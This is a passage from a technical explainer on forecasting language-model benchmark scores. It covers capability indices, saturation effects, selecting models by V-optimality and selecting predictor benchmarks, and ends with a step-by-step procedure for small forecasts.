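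Later data also show faster progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in the index in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon that October. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that a shared measurement artefact could explain both, partly because people design benchmarks around what current models can do. Even without such an artefact, the intervals on the index depend on modelling assumptions, so a 10-point gain doesn't necessarily represent the same improvement at every point on the scale.

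According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Extrapolating at 14 points a year from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 gives about 168 for November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) also describe in *The Epoch Brief* as above the earlier trend. The extrapolation was useful but about 6 points too low, and it would also have been too low in 2024.

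*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a new way of fitting the index, with better-justified margins of error, but saturation still causes difficulties. No finite capability gives a score of 100% on a logistic curve, so analysts often "clip" perfect scores to slightly lower values. With α = 1, clipping to 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while clipping to 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Tim H points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026) that this choice affects the new version of the index.

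### Does one number still suffice for the best models?

A single capability score is probably enough to follow the general trend, but not to forecast performance on a particular kind of task. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests programming, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

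They also describe Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which two principal components explained most of the variance. One was general capability. The other, which Burnham called "Claudiness", combined strong programming with weaker vision and mathematics.

The newest models show similar differences. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scores 170 in mathematics, and the six-point difference between that and its software engineering score equals about five months of progress at 14 points a year. A forecast that used the overall index to predict a programming benchmark would rank these two models in the wrong order.

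Scoring models separately in each field requires tests of suitable difficulty in that field. Epoch AI calculates these scores only for models that score between 5% and 95% on at least two of its benchmarks, because results outside that range are too noisy. As benchmarks saturate, it becomes harder to measure differences across fields that a single overall score doesn't show.

### Have small models caught up, or has the test run out?

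Zhang and colleagues examined how saturation depends on model size. They used the 98th percentile of scores again, but modelled it with parameter count and release date instead of compute:

log-odds of boundary = α + β × log(parameters) + time trend + late-period terms.

One of the late-period terms lets the effect of size change over time. The table shows the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters, and the effect of size, at the earliest and latest dates in the data.

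| Benchmark | Early 13B boundary | Late 13B boundary | Early size effect | Late size effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (hardest level) | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

One study concludes that small models are approaching the top scores in mathematics, while larger models still have an advantage on knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro. The scores support this, but model size has a larger effect in log-odds on MATH than on MMLU-Pro in the late period, which complicates the explanation.

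We can see why by calculating the boundary for a 70-billion-parameter model, assuming natural logarithms. On MMLU-Pro, the boundary rises from 0.52 to about 0.70. On MATH, it rises only from 0.94 to about 0.98, although the odds of a right answer grow by a larger factor than on MMLU-Pro. Larger models may therefore still be considerably better at mathematics, but MATH scores are too close to the maximum to show it. A harder mathematics benchmark could show the difference.

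Some of the 13B models' improvement over time also comes from additional training compute, because newer models of a given size are trained on more text.

### Forecasting from near zero

A new, very hard benchmark has plenty of room at the top, but low scores give little information about its curve. Consider two possible curves for the same benchmark, with capability in arbitrary units:

| Capability | Shallow curve, σ(C − 6) | Steep curve, σ(2C − 8) |
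|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% |
| 5 | 27% | 88% |

If today's best model has a capability of 2, it solves about one problem in 50 on either curve. A weaker model with a capability of 1 would probably solve none. These results can't distinguish the curves, yet the forecasts for a model with a capability of 5 differ by 61 points.

Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most models tested on them are still on the flat part of the curve. One of the hardest benchmarks in their 2025 analysis was FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI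 declared the tier saturated.

The best score rose 93 points in 14 months, near the lower end of the one to three years that Epoch AI gives as typical. If its log-odds rose steadily, the score was between 10% and 90% for only about nine months. A researcher who waited for several models to reach this informative middle range would have had little time left to make a useful forecast. The problems were revised, so the comparison is inexact, but the revision can't plausibly account for most of the rise.

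Forecasts of when a model will reach a particular score can be even less certain. Using scores from only eight frontier models, Pimpale and colleagues estimated that agents would match the expert reference solution on the machine learning benchmark RE-Bench around December 2026. Their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

One end of that interval allows for a long delay because equal uncertainty about the speed of progress produces unequal uncertainty about dates. Suppose the best models need another 100 Elo points, and we expect 100 points a year but could be wrong by 50 in either direction. At 150 points a year, they get there in eight months, which is four months early. At 50 points a year, they take two years, which is a year late.

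### Missing information about the best models

Developers no longer publish training compute for most frontier models, which makes it harder to forecast future models from compute. Pimpale and colleagues used release dates for their agent forecasts partly for this reason. In discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, the lack of compute figures for recent closed models also came up as a likely explanation for gaps in the data. Outside estimates can fill some of these gaps, but errors in those estimates add error to the fit.

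Even accurate compute figures need a correction for better training methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that these methods raise capability by about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute, more than half of the total annual gain of 0.55. This means the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. That factor is very uncertain because it depends on how much capability rises with compute within a model family. Estimates based on Llama and Llama 2 are 5 and 4, while the estimate based on Llama 3.1 is 20.

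Few models are at the frontier at any time, so researchers can't simply collect more data. Some test periods in the back-test by Pimpale and colleagues were only about two months long, which leaves the accuracy of longer forecasts largely untested. The margins of error for individual models are also wide. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch AI's index in late 2025, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, a range equivalent to about half a year of progress. The interval extends further above the score than below it, perhaps because too few of the benchmarks were hard enough to rule out a higher capability.

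The Open LLM Leaderboard had tested every model in the same way, so comparable scores for open models also became harder to find after it closed in March 2025. Results combined from different sources are less uniform. Ho and colleagues combined Epoch AI's own evaluations with outside results, which often came from different prompts or agent software, and used the highest score when a model had several. Developers may also report only their best results. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by including its own tests and independent leaderboards, which publish poor scores as well as good ones. It still warns that some developers optimise heavily for familiar benchmarks, and it sees some evidence that this is more common among open models. If so, the index would make open models look closer to the best closed models than they are.

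## Which models and benchmarks should be tested when the budget is small?

About a dozen models can be enough for a small forecast if their capabilities differ widely and a handful of standard benchmarks covers the skills the new task requires. Standard benchmark scores are often already public, so the main expense is running the new task on every model. Ruan and colleagues fitted their main curves to 47 models, but some of those runs added little information. For example, GPT-J-6B and Pythia-6.9B score within 1 percentage point of each other on MMLU, ARC-C, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, so once one is in the fit, adding the other mostly helps average out noise.

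### Choosing models that differ in capability

The 2024 paper chooses models by V-optimality, a criterion from the statistical theory of experimental design. It needs only the models' capability scores, so an analyst can apply it before running the new task on anything. The chosen set is the one that minimises

Tr(SᵀS (S_MᵀS_M)⁻¹).

S is the table of capability scores for all candidate models, with one row per model and one column per component. S_M contains only the rows of the chosen models. S_MᵀS_M measures how widely the chosen models are spread in each direction, and its inverse is large in any direction where they barely differ. SᵀS gives more weight to directions in which the full set of candidates varies a lot. Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of the result.

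In a straight-line fit, this number is proportional to the total squared error across all candidates that comes from estimating the weights on too few models. With a single component, it is just the sum of squared scores for all candidates divided by the sum for the chosen ones. Suppose five candidates have PC-1 scores of −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, so that their squares add up to 0.40, and we can afford to test two:

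| Scores of the chosen models | Sum of squares | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.25 |
| −0.2 and 0.2 | 0.08 | 5 |
| 0 and 0.2 | 0.04 | 10 |

The two models furthest apart are the best choice, because the same amount of noise changes a line's slope less when its end points are far apart. Testing all five would give 1, the lowest possible value with one component.

With several components, the chosen models also have to differ in their mix of skills. Suppose the candidates' squared scores add up to 0.40 on PC-1 and 0.10 on PC-2, and the two components are uncorrelated in the chosen set. If the chosen models' sums are 0.32 and 0.005, the criterion is 0.40/0.32 + 0.10/0.005 = 21.25, of which PC-2 contributes 20. If swapping in models with more unusual skills raises the second sum to 0.05 and leaves the first unchanged, the criterion falls to 3.25. This is a good reason to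 include a family that specialises in code, even if nobody plans to use it.

As printed, the criterion has no term for the constant α in the fitted curve, so two models at the same extreme would look as good as one at each end. Adding a column of ones to S fixes this. The criterion also assumes a straight line instead of an S-shaped curve, so it may favour a very weak model that gets an uninformative 0% on the new task.

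### How many models are enough?

Ruan and colleagues select models by family, including either all of a family's members or none. They expect researchers to find such sets easier to interpret and more natural to use. Selecting by family also makes the search easy, since 21 families give only about 2 million combinations, while there are tens of trillions of ways to choose 12 individual models from 77.

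The test of the selection method used GSM8K with chain-of-thought and self-consistency. With more than eight selected models, the fitted curves settled close to those from the full set of 47, and fits to 12 models kept the overall prediction accuracy. Randomly chosen models gave much worse predictions, even with 16 or 20 models. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the test uses one benchmark and the published examples of random choice come from a single random seed.

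Eight models is also close to the minimum because the curve has five adjustable parameters. Fitting it to eight models leaves only three extra results to average out noise, while twelve would leave seven.

For future studies with a budget of 12 models, the paper recommends:

- Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B
- Llama-3 8B and 70B
- DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, 6.7B and 33B
- Falcon 1B, 7B, 40B and 180B

The researchers chose this recommended set from all the models. The set of 12 that passed the test is a different one, which they chose from the 47 weaker models. They included Llama-2 in both cases. The recommended list is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that the criterion selects strong general models, weak general models and a family of code specialists.

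To rebuild the list of models, an analyst needs a table of current models with scores on the same benchmarks. The PROTEUS-2K dataset from Zhang and colleagues is a convenient starting point because it covers newer families, all evaluated with the same procedure. The analyst then runs PCA on the table and searches the families again with the published code. To report results in equivalent compute, the analyst also needs to replace Llama-2 with a current family of several sizes. Base models and post-trained models should have separate lists, since a curve fitted to one kind may not fit the other.

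### Taking cost into account

V-optimal selection, as published, limits the number of models but not the cost of running them. The 12-model list totals 437 billion parameters, and Falcon 180B accounts for 41% of that. The paper's alternative list of 12 models, each with at most about 7 billion parameters, totals about 57 billion. It would be much cheaper to run, but all 12 models might score near zero on a hard task.

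Zhang and colleagues consider cost when choosing which models to test. Their balanced I-optimal design is for estimating the capability boundary, which separates the top 2% of post-trained models from the rest. They divide the range of compute into bins and choose models to minimise the average variance of the estimated boundary at the bins' midpoints. Unlike the 2024 criterion, this calculation accounts for the boundary's S-shape. Shifting the curve sideways changes the predicted score about 13 times as much at the middle of the curve as it does 98% of the way up, so models in the middle are the most informative about the curve's position. Models at the two ends are still needed to locate the floor and the ceiling.

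A second term rewards balance:

balance = sum over bins of log(number of chosen models in the bin + a small constant).

The second model in a bin adds about 0.69 to this sum, while the eleventh adds about 0.10. Without this term, the selected models could cluster at a few levels of compute, and the fit would then rely heavily on the assumed shape of the curve everywhere else.

The algorithm measures the budget in model parameters. It starts with up to four models, two at the extremes of compute and two near the expected middle of the curve, and fits an initial curve to them. It then repeatedly adds the model with the largest gain per parameter until the budget runs out.

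The error fell quickly as the budget grew, then leveled off somewhere between 20% and 50% of the budget needed to test every model. For GPQA and MuSR, 5% was enough to get nearly the same boundary as the full data. The published results don't include a random sample with the same budget, so we can't tell how much of the saving comes from the design and how much from the leaderboard's many similar models.

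The share of models that 20% of the budget covers also depends on their size. If cost is proportional to parameter count, 20% of the budget for testing ten 70B models and a hundred 7B models would pay for four of the large ones or forty of the small ones. Parameter count is only a rough guide to cost, because a reasoning model may write many times more text per question than an ordinary model of the same size.

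The 2024 method works better for a forecast based on a dozen models. A dozen are too few to locate the top 2%, since on average only about 0.25 of them would be above that line. But the newer design's two main ideas, accounting for cost and covering every part of the range, are also useful for small forecasts.

### Choosing the predictor benchmarks

The predictor benchmarks should cover the abilities that the new task requires. A lack of such coverage may explain the imperfect 2024 forecast for phonetic transliteration. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) tested this problem more systematically. When a whole group of benchmarks was left out of the selection, the chosen benchmarks predicted that group no better than randomly chosen ones did.

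Using a near-duplicate of the target benchmark as a predictor makes a forecast look better than it is. Ruan and colleagues removed GSM8K before predicting arithmetic for this reason, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos keep only one version of each benchmark in their table of public scores. If the only aim is to estimate one score on a small budget, a near-duplicate may well be the best predictor available. But it can't show whether general capabilities predict the task, and weak models that score near zero on the target will probably score near zero on the near-duplicate too.

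Using near-duplicate benchmarks as predictors mostly wastes money, but a second version of a short test can be worth running because it reduces noise. At 50% accuracy, a 30-problem mathematics contest has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and averaging two such contests reduces it to about 6.5. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say this is why their selection method sometimes picks two contests of the same kind.

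Benchmarks on which most of the candidates score near the ceiling or the floor should go, since they hardly separate the models.

Every model should be tested on each benchmark under the same conditions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that randomness in a model's output can change its score by 1 to 3 points between runs, and that different evaluation software can change it by more than 5. Even a 2-point error on HumanEval raised the predicted odds by half in the 2024 subtraction formula. As with agent software, the slope will also be biased if only the stronger models' scores come from their developers' own reports.

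### How small can a set of benchmarks be?

*How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that a few tasks can predict results on many others. The researchers searched 313 BIG-Bench tasks for small subsets that could predict a new model family's results on the rest. The best of 5,000 random subsets of eight tasks did as well as the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, and typical random subsets of 16 also matched BIG-Bench Hard. BIG-Bench Hard was a poor sample for this purpose because its creators had picked tasks for their difficulty. Grouping similar tasks and taking one from each group also worked well, which suggests that variety matters more than difficulty. The data covered only six model families, all from 2023 or earlier.

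Smola's method formalises the idea of variety. It gives every benchmark a credit equal to its highest correlation with any benchmark in the chosen set, so a chosen benchmark has a credit of 1. It then adds the benchmark that raises the total credit most. Suppose algebra is in the set, and geometry correlates with it at 0.9, and history and literature at 0.5 each. Adding geometry raises the total by only 0.1. If history and literature correlate with each other at 0.8, adding history raises the total by 0.5 for history itself and 0.3 for literature, so the method adds history next.

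The table shows how much of the variance in the other benchmarks' scores the chosen benchmarks explained, for models left out of the selection. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average.

| Table of scores | One chosen | One random | Five chosen | Five random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 MMLU subjects, 5,452 models | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards, 118 models | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
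| 49 benchmarks from BenchPress, 83 models | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Only the differences on MMLU are statistically significant. On the sparse BenchPress table, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled from public reports, no selection method clearly beat random choice, because too few models have scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations well. Careful selection therefore seems to help most when the budget allows very few benchmarks and many models already have scores on all of them.

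Accounting for the subjects' different lengths makes a larger difference. With a budget of 1% of MMLU's questions, Smola's selection, which accounts for length, explained 84% of the variance, compared with 71% for random choice and 37% for a selection that ignored length.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos are more optimistic about choosing benchmarks from such sparse data. Their main table has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the scores filled in. When they hid half of each model's known scores, their method predicted the hidden ones with a median error of 4.6 points. They also looked for the five benchmarks that best recover the rest:

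| Set | Benchmarks | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Any cost | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.93 points |
| Low cost | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500, AIME 2026 | 4.55 points |

Both sets did clearly better than random ones. However, the researchers used the same scores to choose the sets and to measure the error, while Smola tested on models left out of the selection. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement, although the two studies also used different versions of the table and different measures of error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos themselves advise repeating the selection whenever the table changes.

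Their test on later models was stricter. For each of 27 models, they used only data from earlier releases plus a few of the new model's own scores, picked at random. The median error fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of that fall is automatic, because the known scores count as errors of zero. If a model has 25 scores and ten are known, the median of all 25 errors is the third-smallest of the 15 errors on predicted scores. The figure for ten scores therefore makes the method look considerably more accurate than it is.

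A language model can also predict benchmark scores. Given the scores of five similar models, GPT-5.5 had a median error of 3.5 points with the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 points without them. The names may have helped it recall published results.

Several newer methods make use of other information:

- *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) uses saved answers to individual questions. It matches the accuracy of ordinary sampling with up to eight times fewer questions, and reduces the error in filling gaps by up to 28% when combined with a method like that of Zeng and Papailiopoulos.
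- *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) compares the text of the questions and needs no scores at all, which could help with benchmarks that few models have taken. It puts near-duplicates at the end of its recommended order.
- *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) fills gaps with a model pretrained on artificial tables, so the analyst doesn't have to train anything on the benchmark scores.

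All these methods save money on testing a new model. Predicting scores on a new task still requires results on that task from a range of models, unless the task's questions closely resemble those of an existing benchmark. Estimating a missing predictor score also can't replace measuring it, because the estimate contains only information already in the table.

### A procedure for a small forecast

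Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, and the numbers in it are rules of thumb.

1. Fix the task's prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring rule. Decide how large an error the forecast can have and still be useful.
2. List at least 30 candidate models with known release dates and standard benchmark scores from one evaluation set-up. Set aside the newest models, including at least four from different families, before running the task on any of them.
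3. Choose five to eight predictor benchmarks that cover the abilities the task needs. Drop near-duplicates of the task and benchmarks on which most candidates score near the floor or ceiling.
4. Run the task on a weak, a middling and a strong model from the older group. If all three score near zero, a curve fitted now will be mostly guesswork, so add easier questions or wait for stronger models.
5. Use V-optimality to choose about 12 of the older models, preferably in whole families. Check the total cost, and make sure that at least four or five of them are likely to score between 10% and 90%.
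6. Run PCA on the older models only, then fit one curve with PC-1 alone and another with three components. Save both formulas before testing the newer models. If their predictions differ widely, report the range.
7. Run the task on the newer models and compare the forecast's average error with two baselines that ignore capability: the older models' average score and their best score. The second can be hard to beat. If the best older model scored 60% and three newer ones score 58%, 62% and 65%, predicting 60% for all of them misses by only 3 points on average.
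8. If the forecast beats both baselines, refit it with all the models and use it for models of similar strength. Repeat the test on later releases when developers change their training recipes.
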